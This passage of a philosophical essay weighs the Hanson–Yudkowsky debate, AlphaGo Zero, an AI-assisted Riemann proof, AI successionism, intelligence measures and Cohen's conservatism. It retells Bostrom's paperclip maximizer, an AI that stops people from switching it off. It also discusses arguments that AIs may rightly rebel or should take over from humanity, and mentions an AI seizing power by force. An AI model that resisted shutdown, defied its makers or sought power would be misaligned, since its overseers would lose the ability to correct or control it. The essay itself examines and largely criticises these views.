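The sum runs over the possible moves, and the full formula also has a term that keeps the network's internal numbers small. The squared term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The term with the sum shrinks as the network's first guess comes closer to the move the search preferred. The next search therefore starts from a better guess and finds even better moves for the network to copy.

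After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human players learn as beginners.

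In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He had told Hanson that accumulated human skills were "crap", and now a program played Go better without using any of the human tradition. A single laboratory had built it, with a simpler design than earlier versions. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the laboratory should have needed many specialized parts from other companies. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, but pointed out that humans had still needed centuries to learn it.

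Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Software that does many different jobs has usually needed complicated combinations of such tools, and he expected broad AI to need them too. He said the best evidence would be how complex the most broadly capable systems turned out to be.

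### How developers train a language model

Language models are much broader than a Go program, so they are a better test of what Hanson said. A model starts as a network whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are random. Its developers feed it a vast amount of human text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave the actual next word, so it is about 0.7 when q is one half and 4.6 when q is one in a hundred. Training adjusts billions of weights to lower the average penalty. Learning grammar lowers it somewhat, but predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires learning some chemistry.

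The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the approaches that earn a reward more likely. Sometimes the reward comes from people who rate the model's answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The approaches that training strengthens include some that no person has demonstrated.

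Hanson's supporters can point to the first stage of training, where the model learns from a large part of everything people have written. Choosing that text takes skill. Google's 2023 report on its model PaLM 2 credited 18 people for work on the data and fewer for work on the architecture.

Yudkowsky's supporters can point to how short and general the program is. Nobody wrote one module for poems and another for chemistry. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that with the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialized programs. Yudkowsky later said that general systems had needed even simpler designs than he had argued for in the debate with Hanson.

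The program that trains a language model is simple, but the trained model is one of the most complicated things anyone has built. Hanson's test therefore favours Yudkowsky if the complexity that matters is in the design, and Hanson if it is in what the model has learned, which is where Hanson always said most of it would be.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

In 2023, a reader went through about 700 pages of the debate and scored the predictions that could be checked by then. The reader thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but other readers disputed several of the scores.

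| Question | Score in 2023 | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Would hand-coding knowledge, as in Cyc, lead to capable AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Cyc still had paying customers |
| Would AI arrive before working copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little | Both men had been very unsure about dates |
| Would AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers mostly train new models from scratch, and merging two models works best when they began as the same one |
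| Would computing power matter as much as clever algorithms? | Hanson, who stressed hardware | Much of the computing power was useless until someone found algorithms that could exploit it |
| Would AI need human knowledge? | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | AlphaGo Zero did not need it, but language models did |
| Would progress come from a few big insights? | Unclear | The answer depends on what counts as an insight |

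Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Anyone who believed him would have been very surprised that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. One reader defended him by imagining that either modern chips or modern research papers were sent back to 2008. The reader thought the papers would have helped more, because researchers could have got quite far with them on the machines they had.

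Hanson's clearest mistake, apart from Cyc, was about generality. Some readers recalled that he expected builders to engineer each skill separately, which would have made a model like GPT-3 very surprising. Another reader thought the success of deep learning contradicted both men in different ways. This seems right, since neither gave much weight to the possibility that a simple design could become capable by learning from huge amounts of text with huge computing power.

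The scoring is also limited by unclear predictions, whatever weights are used. One reader compared parts of the debate to astrology because people who knew the outcome still could not agree on what the debaters had predicted.

### Fresh search and stored search

Solving a hard problem usually involves search, which means trying possibilities and keeping what works. A chess player can find a checkmate by searching at the board, or can remember it from a book that records the result of someone else's search. Much of what Hanson calls content consists of results stored from earlier searches, including many of the tools and customs that make up cumulative culture. Skill at working out solutions by search, without relying on stored results, is much of what Yudkowsky calls intelligence.

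AlphaGo Zero is a rare case where the contributions of stored results and search can be measured separately. Silver and colleagues took the final version, which had trained for 40 days, and switched off its search, so that it played whichever move its network rated highest. Using only the results stored in its network, it scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. That was almost as high as the 3,144 scored by the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which also used a great deal of search.

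With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose by more than 2,000 points, to 5,185. A player that far behind would almost never win a game. So searching during play greatly improved even a network that had already trained on 29 million games.

Search and knowledge stored from past games cannot fully replace each other. An empty Go board allows 361 first moves and 360 replies to each, or about 130,000 pairs. A search that spread 1,600 continuations evenly over these pairs would cover little more than 1% of them and look only two moves ahead. AlphaGo Zero can search usefully because its network uses what it learned from past games to direct the search. But that stored knowledge is least reliable in positions unlike any that came before.

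AlphaGo Zero therefore did rely on accumulated content, though Yudkowsky's account can give the impression that it didn't. It generated this content itself, by playing more than a million games a day, instead of using human content. At least in Go, this is evidence against Hanson's belief that an AI needs to inherit most of its content from a large economy, but not against his belief that a capable system contains a great deal of content.

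Language models draw on several kinds of search. Their training text holds the results of centuries of human search, and reinforcement learning adds results from the model's own attempts. A model that works through a problem at length before answering is also doing a new search. For any given answer, it may be impossible to tell from the outside whether the model remembered the key step, adapted something similar or worked it out.

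### Large models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think stored human knowledge matters most. They group language models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of producers and buyers know into one number. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of letter writers and the people who rated the model's answers.

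They deny that such models are intelligent agents. People and other animals act on the world, notice when their beliefs fail and form new ones, whereas a large model summarizes and rearranges what people have recorded. They argue that making the models bigger will not change this, and that the models will tend to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their data or completely new. They add that imitation would be pointless if nobody invented anything worth imitating.

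This describes well how a model learns from text, but it is less convincing about reinforcement learning, which Farrell and colleagues discuss mainly as a way of adding more human judgment through ratings. When a program checks the answers, nobody has to judge each attempt, and a rewarded attempt may be one that no person has ever written down. Farrell and colleagues also say that language models have no conception of truth and falsity. Even if they are right, a model trained with a reliable checker can still learn to produce true answers.

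### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect human knowledge to become a much less important source of AI abilities. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton is the reinforcement learning pioneer who asked whether an AI takeover would be so bad. They argue that imitating people can make an AI competent at many things but is unlikely to take it far beyond people. Developers have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, and existing text doesn't contain theorems and inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

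Silver and Sutton imagine that an AI trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AIs will have to do the same. Human raters can also hold an AI back, because they will not reward a good idea they fail to appreciate. So the rewards should come from measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material.

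Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs it learned from. That fraction understates the human contribution, because AlphaProof started from the human proofs, and people also created the formal language and the checker.

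Silver and Sutton want AIs to learn mostly on their own, supported by a small amount of human data. They acknowledge that earlier programs that learned by trial and error were confined to games and simulations, and that training on human text produced much broader abilities.

As with human inventions, physical tests take time. A proof checker can establish whether a proof is correct without an experiment, but a change of diet may take months to show its effects. Mathematics is therefore unusually favourable for testing their forecast, and success there does not show that medicine will advance as quickly.

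### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, tightly limits how irregularly the primes can spread out. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

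Much of the proof came from existing mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) cites Alpöge as saying that the proof descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting, for curves over finite number systems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that volunteers have been writing in Lean for years.

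Yet Alpöge and Claude could not simply cite the published theorems they needed, because the final results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code has to prove anything that Mathlib does not, and the archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Knowing that a theorem is true, and roughly why, is stored knowledge, but turning that knowledge into code that a checker accepts takes new work.

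Some of the central reasoning was new too. Stepanov's method uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, which has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the method through a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one system of symmetries to another. Mathematicians already knew about both Stepanov's method and theta lifts, but using one to imitate the other was new. A model would be unlikely to do this if it could only repeat common patterns in its training text, or if it had never learned the mathematics.

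Human guidance also mattered. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge first directed the search at a simpler setting and then moved it to one where two ideas might work together. The work took about six weeks, whereas Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. But Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the proof, so he can hardly have dictated them.

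An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of how much the guidance helped. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member challenged a research version of Claude to take on the hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a longstanding result on a related problem, the minimum share of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the line. Claude succeeded later that year with Alpöge's help, but the later attempt may also have used a better model or more computing time, so we can't credit the whole difference to his guidance.

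Counting lines of code does not help divide the credit either. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof passed every check. Rubinstein has also compiled a list of the published results that the original code uses. The list can show how much older mathematics went into the proof, but not how hard it was to find and combine the right results.

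Percentages make sense when contributions add up, so they may not be a good way to divide credit for this proof. If any one of the older number theory, Claude's search or Alpöge's direction had been missing, there might have been no proof.

The history of some other results is disputed. Scientific American reported on OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied all the allegations. Whether Buckmaster is right affects how much credit the AI deserves for choosing its approach, but readers can't determine that from the proof.

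People can also contribute by choosing a good problem. Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old question in algebra, in July 2026, and Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting it (Fortune, 2026). Mathew said that people could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Until someone can tell that story, other mathematicians can use the result but will learn little from it about how to solve the next problem.

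The mathematical literature alone cannot explain why these results came in 2026, because human mathematicians had been working from nearly the same books and papers for years. The change was in the AI systems, which got far more out of the same material. This is strong evidence against treating the models as little more than a convenient lookup tool, but it does not show whether they improved through better designs, more practice on checkable problems or more computing power.

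The Riemann proof also partly supports Hanson's view. Mathematicians had studied the hypothesis since 1859, and thousands of published results assume that it is true, as Maier notes. Claude therefore had plenty of human work to start from. An important problem that hardly anyone had written about would be a much stronger test of whether an AI needs such work.

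## Is the ability to solve problems valuable in itself?

Almost everyone agrees that general problem-solving ability has instrumental value. People have used it to develop vaccines and build bridges. Some people think it is also valuable for its own sake. If they are right, humans could pass on something valuable to their AI successors even if nearly everything else were lost.

The ability to solve problems seems to matter because understanding and creating require it, and the final value seems to lie in those activities. Many of the things people value for their own sake, such as understanding a proof, writing a novel or working out what they owe a friend, consist largely of using this ability, which is a good reason to think it valuable in itself. But a mind that had the ability and slept through its whole existence would seem to lack what makes the ability worth having.

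### Universal explainers

Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and that any AI with this ability would be a person with rights.

Deutsch's argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* starts with the claim that the brain's hardware is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it could run any program that any other computer can run. A machine might be faster or remember more, but people could use the same technology to extend their own thinking.

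Some people, including the astronomer Martin Rees, suspect that humans can't understand certain ideas, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that if an alien's brain had a special part for grasping such an idea, that part would be a computer, and people could add a device that did the same computation. Likewise, he says, someone born without the brain tissue needed for love could get an implant that sent the right signals. On this view, humans, aliens and thinking machines have the same range of possible thoughts.

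The moral part of the argument comes from Deutsch's essay. Anything that creates explanations has to guess and criticize, and some of its guesses are about what to aim for. Programmers improved chess programs by restricting them more and more to winning moves. A thinking machine could decide to play the most interesting move instead, invent another game, or refuse to play. Deutsch concludes that words like "morality", "disobedience" and "person" apply to such a machine. He argues that building one that had to play chess would be as immoral as raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life, and that the machine would be entitled to rebel.

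Even if all this is true, it only affects how we should treat a thinking machine once it exists. It doesn't follow that we should prefer such machines to humans or make more of them, just as parents who owe a great deal to their children have no duty to have more.

It also leaves open whether a cleverer machine would matter more morally. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether beings with vastly greater reasoning ability might deserve more moral consideration than humans. He suspects that the theories behind this idea should be stated in egalitarian terms, so that greater reasoning ability doesn't imply greater moral standing. The problem-solving ability Deutsch describes fits an egalitarian version well, because he treats it as something a creature either has or lacks.

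### What "in principle" leaves out

The main objection to Deutsch is that we can infer little about a system's speed, memory or actual performance from what it can do in principle. A person with a pencil and enough paper can run any program. But a large language model can use about a trillion calculations to produce one word, and at one calculation every ten seconds, the person would need about 317,000 years to do the same.

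Deutsch answers that people can use the machine's speed. But Alpöge had all the speed he needed and still has not mastered large parts of the proof he and Claude found. Performance also depends on method. Checking every route through 30 cities at a billion routes per second would take about 140 trillion years, but a cleverer method finds the shortest one in less than a second. Universality implies that a human and an AI could both use the cleverer method, but not that they would be equally likely to discover it.

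More than a fifth of American adults fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they have trouble with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether such a person could really have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, people's existing ideas and lack of desire to learn hold them back. He pointed to his own relatives, who had to emigrate and so quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

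Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some unnoticed trait the twins share. That is possible, but he could not say what the trait was, and it would have to affect many different sets of parents. Inherited differences in how easily people learn seem the simpler explanation.

This weakens Deutsch's claim that AIs could never be to humans as humans are to insects. It weakens his claim about rights much less, because a person who struggles with a deposit slip has the same rights as a physicist.

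Deutsch's moral claim is harder to defend for creatures that explain nothing. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, apparently testing a theory about how doors work. Deutsch attributed this to a very sophisticated program in the cat's genes, with no creativity involved. He may be right, but the cat can still be hurt, and most people think that matters. A newborn's pain matters too. The ability to explain might be enough to make something a person, but it cannot be the only reason to care about a creature.

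### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor" and let it take over. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining this successor as something that exceeds the whole human race in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" makes it sound as if moral value follows once something is clever and durable enough.

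Faggella gave a better reason at a symposium he organized in New York in September 2025. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and have kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? This reason requires experience as well as ability, so a brilliant machine that felt nothing would not qualify. Rees apparently agrees that consciousness is required, since his interview on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

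Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Faggella could accept this, because things could have value to conscious successors too. A bigger problem is that his argument supports adding conscious AIs to the world more clearly than replacing people with them, since creating the AIs doesn't require people to disappear. Faggella thinks humans will probably fade away whatever they do, and he hopes to arrange "a nice way of bowing out", but that forecast gives no reason to welcome the result.

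Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that people should prevent human extinction. They think planning for a successor that could preserve that value and hand it down would make sense only if something like an incurable virus were about to end humanity.

Sutton's case begins with a prediction. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AIs, or humans augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed humans as they are now.

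The last step is doubtful as a general rule. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not end up in charge of it, and few members of parliament are top mathematicians. The rule might still hold when the gap in ability is large enough, as it did between humans and chimpanzees. None of the four steps is a claim that succession would be good, and Sutton himself says it could turn out well or badly.

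He welcomes it for separate reasons. Life so far has consisted of replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. He says designed minds will understand how they work and be able to change themselves. He ranks this with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. He thinks people are free to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He also has a low opinion of humanity's record, which makes him more open to change.

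Patel replied that kinship offers little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be happy to hand the future to them. He also pointed out that people do not fully understand the AIs they are building. This weakens Sutton's idea of an age of design, since developers train today's models without knowing in detail what the billions of weights do.

When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give them. But he then proposed one, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on others. He also favours "decentralized cooperation" between humans and AIs over a single common purpose, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). These conditions are sensible, but they restrict what capable agents may do. A highly intelligent AI that seized power by force would satisfy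 all four steps of his argument while breaking his rule against imposed change.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such views are spreading because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and people feel better if they can see their own replacement as heroic or inevitable. That may be true of many people who hold these views, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

### A score for achieving goals

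The case against treating ability as good in itself is easiest to see in a formal definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter is known for a mathematical theory of ideal agents. Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and Υ(π) is its intelligence score. An environment, μ, is a program that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

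K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments have a low K, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives them more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 13-bit program has an eighth of that. An agent therefore gets a high score by doing well in very many environments, especially simple ones.

A simulated hospital could give an agent a reward of 1 when a patient recovers, and another could be identical except that it gives the reward when the patient dies. Their programs are almost equally long, so they count almost equally toward the agent's intelligence score. An agent that cures patients in the first hospital and kills them in the second gets the full reward in both. An agent that cures patients in both gets about half as much in total, so it has a lower intelligence score because it refuses to kill.

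Legg and Hutter meant the formula to measure intelligence, not worth, so this result is not a flaw in it. But anyone who wanted to fill the universe with as much of this quantity as possible would have to accept the result. Deutsch would not, and his idea of general ability is very different from theirs. Under the formula, a machine that stopped trying to win at chess because it had thought of something more interesting would also lose points.

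The measure has well-known problems. No program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers cannot apply the measure directly to real agents, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes. The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it, and *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the right choice of computer can make any software agent score as optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, to justify favouring simple environments. Researchers still use the definition as a rough guide, as in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Fixing any of these problems would change which agents score highest, but the scores would still not depend on whether the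 agents' goals are good.

### The paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One way to see why is to think of an agent as having one part that predicts what each possible plan would lead to and another that ranks those results. A programmer could replace the second part without affecting the predictions.

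His best-known illustration, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells, is a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips. It would start with wire and factories, then work out that people might switch it off. That would mean fewer paperclips, so it would stop them. Eventually it would need more metal and energy than people were willing to give up. It would not have to hate anyone or make a mistake. Even if it fully understood that its makers were horrified, this would not change how it ranked the results.

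The thesis is only that a mind like the paperclip maximizer is possible. Whether developers are likely to build one depends on how they train AIs, and on how much of human values has to survive for a future to be worth having. But the possibility alone is a problem for the view that problem-solving ability is good in itself, because it means a universe could contain an enormous amount of that ability and hardly anything else of value.

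Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, often expect wiser minds to find better goals. Humans have changed their views on slavery partly by thinking harder about it, and one might expect a mind that can prove the Riemann hypothesis to recognize that making paperclips does not justify killing.

This argument doesn't show that a mind that learns a moral fact will care about it. Someone can learn every rule of etiquette and still be rude. Some realists reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat moved to avoid it. But even then, an AI might correctly predict all of our moral judgments without making any itself. Others might say that a mind with such a silly goal would not really be wise. That is fair, but it makes having good aims part of being wise, so the claim is no longer about problem-solving ability.

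Forethought, a research group, discusses a more careful version of the realist hope. It sets out a case for handing control to AIs that are willing to change their values in response to careful philosophy, because a world that locked in current human values would probably miss almost everything of value. It also considers the worry that the moral truths these AIs found would be so alien that humans would hate the result. But the proposal requires people to choose AIs with this willingness, which would be unnecessary if great ability brought it automatically.

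Deutsch objects to the paperclip story for another reason. He thinks goals are ideas like any others, which a thinking mind keeps criticizing and improving. He argues that restricting a mind's creativity to one goal would make it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and therefore a poor conqueror. His evidence is human prehistory, when, he says, cultures stagnated because they suppressed creativity.

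Recent AI is evidence against at least part of this. Deutsch thinks a stream of external rewards badly harms creative thought. Yet developers use such rewards to train models in mathematics, and Claude supplied the decisive idea for the Riemann proof while working toward a goal that people had set. Proving a theorem is a far narrower task than running the world, so Deutsch could still be right that a fixed goal would cripple an AI in that larger role. But he has not shown that fixed goals and original ideas are incompatible.

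### Ability without experience

Even an AI with admirable goals might feel nothing, like the one Yudkowsky imagined, which makes discoveries that nobody enjoys. This would not matter much if people were around to benefit from its work, but it might matter more than anything else if the AI had replaced them.

Deutsch's argument all but rules out such a machine. He says that an implant could restore someone's capacity for love by computing the right signals, which assumes that love requires only the right computation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation may not be enough, and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

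Evidence about an AI's abilities cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expect the same behavior from a sufficiently good computation. Definitions of intelligence do not help either, since Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on what an agent does, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explicitly excludes consciousness. The uncertainty makes Faggella's plan especially risky. If he hands over the future and Seth is right, the flame he wants to protect will go out without the successors being able to notice.

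### "Smart Enough to Go Extinct?"

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions an assumption that nearly everyone else in this debate makes, that general intelligence is at least good for those who have it. He distinguishes a trait's survival value, or how much it helps a species to last, from its instrumental value and its intrinsic value (his term for final value). Most of his evidence is about survival.

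Homo sapiens has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs, which have very little brain, have lasted some 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria have lasted for billions. When an asteroid wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, animals were more likely to survive if they were small, burrowed or lived in water, and ate many kinds of food. Mammals' brains grew larger afterwards. Birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, but larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. A trait can therefore help individuals survive while making their species more likely to go extinct.

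Klotz then argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming, and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. He attributes the danger to general intelligence itself, since a mind that can change its surroundings in powerful ways can do so faster than it can foresee the consequences. Even an AI with goals people approved of would have this problem.

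Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks because it sets one species against a whole group of related ones. A typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. Humans also belong to groups, such as the primates, that are far older than the 300,000 years our species has existed. And as Klotz admits, we notice the simple creatures that lasted and forget the many that died out.

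His evidence from mass extinctions has a similar weakness. None of the animals that faced them had general intelligence in his sense, so the evidence shows that somewhat larger brains didn't help against an asteroid. A species with telescopes and rockets is in a different position. Klotz considers this the best objection to his argument, but calls it speculative because no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction. It is a little less speculative than he suggests, since in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. His point about self-made dangers is much stronger, and asteroid defence doesn't address it.

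He concludes that the human record is too short to show that general intelligence helps a species last, and that such intelligence may instead make a species die out sooner. The first conclusion is well supported, and the second is a reasonable worry, though it is based on a single species that has not died out.

These conclusions have almost no bearing on worth. Klotz grants that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be valuable however long a species lasts, and he asks whether they outweigh the risks. But he goes too far in arguing that the practical case for building general AI is a claim about "survival-relevant value", which his evidence undermines. A drug that ends migraines makes millions of lives better whether humanity lasts another thousand years or another million. His evidence bears most directly on the views of people who count durability as part of a successor's worth,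 as Faggella does when he lists the ability to survive. Hanson also requires a successor to be adaptive, according to The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*. Durability can't be the only measure of a successor's worth, though, because cyanobacteria would then be worthier than any AI so far.

Klotz's one ethical conclusion is that people have a duty to be cautious before creating machines that might be conscious. He compares the makers of such machines to parents, who bring someone into existence without their consent and are responsible for the conditions that person will live in. If general intelligence tends to destroy those who have it, giving it to a being that can suffer might harm that being. The evolutionary evidence gives some support to this worry, but the duty comes from the possibility of suffering, so people would have it even toward a conscious machine that was not very clever.

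## Should existing culture and institutions be preserved for their own sake?

Some philosophers think people should keep parts of their accumulated culture even when a replacement would be at least as useful. If these philosophers are right, a future with better tools, laws and stories could still lack something that people had good reason to keep.

The language of an imaginary island has a million speakers and six centuries of poems and plays. The islanders might go on speaking it. The last speaker might die after scholars had recorded every word, text and accent, so that the language survived only in an archive. The islanders might switch to a richer language, with finer distinctions and a larger literature. Or people might give the language up while machines went on using it among themselves and writing new poems in it.

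Someone who cares only about how much value the world contains would favour the richer language if the gain was bigger than the loss from switching. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this attitude was a mistake.

### Cohen's defence of what already exists

Cohen was a Marxist, but his *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something of greater value. Michael Otsuka, who edited Cohen's papers after his death in 2009, explains in an *Editor's Preface* that Cohen took up the subject when someone proposed that his Oxford college, All Souls, accept outside funding.

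*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates Cohen's position with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo could break up the statue and use its rare material to make an even more beautiful Eve, and everyone agreed that he would succeed. On Cohen's view, he should still keep David, because exchanging it would treat the statue as a mere container for beauty.

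Cohen defends valuing a good thing as the particular thing it is, an attitude he calls "valuing the valuable." The island's poets can make puns that work in no other language, which gives even a stranger on another continent some reason to want the language to continue. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, applies the principle to practices, traditions, cultures and institutions as well as to works of art.

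Valuing the valued means valuing a thing for its place in someone's life, even if it is not good in itself. A bride may keep her wedding dress though she could afford a finer one. An islander may love her language because her grandmother scolded her in it, and she would still have that reason if the language's literature were mediocre.

A complete archive would save the island's grammar and poems, but it would not keep people talking, quarrelling and making new jokes in the language. Cohen's view therefore implies a serious loss if the value lay in speaking the language, and a smaller one if it lay in the texts. The loss need not be permanent. Hardly anyone spoke Hebrew as a mother tongue for well over a thousand years, but people prayed and wrote in it, and in the late nineteenth century families began raising children in it again.

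Cohen accepted some change at All Souls, as long as the college kept its identity. Pugh and his co-authors call such changes "organic". The college's identity survived the move from quills to computers, but turning the chapel into a gym would damage it. A slow change is not necessarily organic, because a glass tower in the main quad would be just as jarring if it took decades to build.

By this standard the islanders could borrow thousands of foreign words and still keep their language, but switching to another language would replace it, even if the switch took three generations. The boundary is vague, though. Speakers of modern English cannot read Old English without training, yet nobody ever replaced the language. Cohen's view is little help in judging the kind of future Hanson expects, in which content changes piece by piece until little of the original is left.

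### How much better must a replacement be?

Cohen accepted that a replacement could be good enough to justify the loss, but thought people should still regret what they gave up. In an earlier draft, he declined to say how heavily his principle should weigh against others. Harry (2007) partly disagreed with that refusal in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about the draft.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, writes the rule as a formula. People should replace x with y only if

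y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y stand for the value each thing has in itself, and Δ(x) is the extra weight x gets because it exists. Suppose the island language is worth 100 and gets an extra 10. A language worth 108 is not good enough to replace it, but one worth 115 is.

Bader points out that a replacement also gets extra weight once it exists. Before switching to the language worth 108, the islanders would expect to lose 110 and gain 108. Afterwards, their grandchildren would count 110 lost and 118 gained, and conclude that the switch was right. The formula has another odd result if the islanders mistakenly chose the language worth 108 when they should have chosen the one worth 115. Switching to the better language would now gain them only 7, which is less than the extra 10 given to an existing language, so they should keep the one they have.

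These results would be strange for a price, but they are familiar from people's attachments. A couple may agree that they should have waited to have a child, and still not want to exchange their child for the one they would have had later. Bader thinks Cohen should treat existing things as having a status that people must respect, rather than a bonus added to a total. This avoids having to add up values, but it makes it harder to say when a replacement is good enough.

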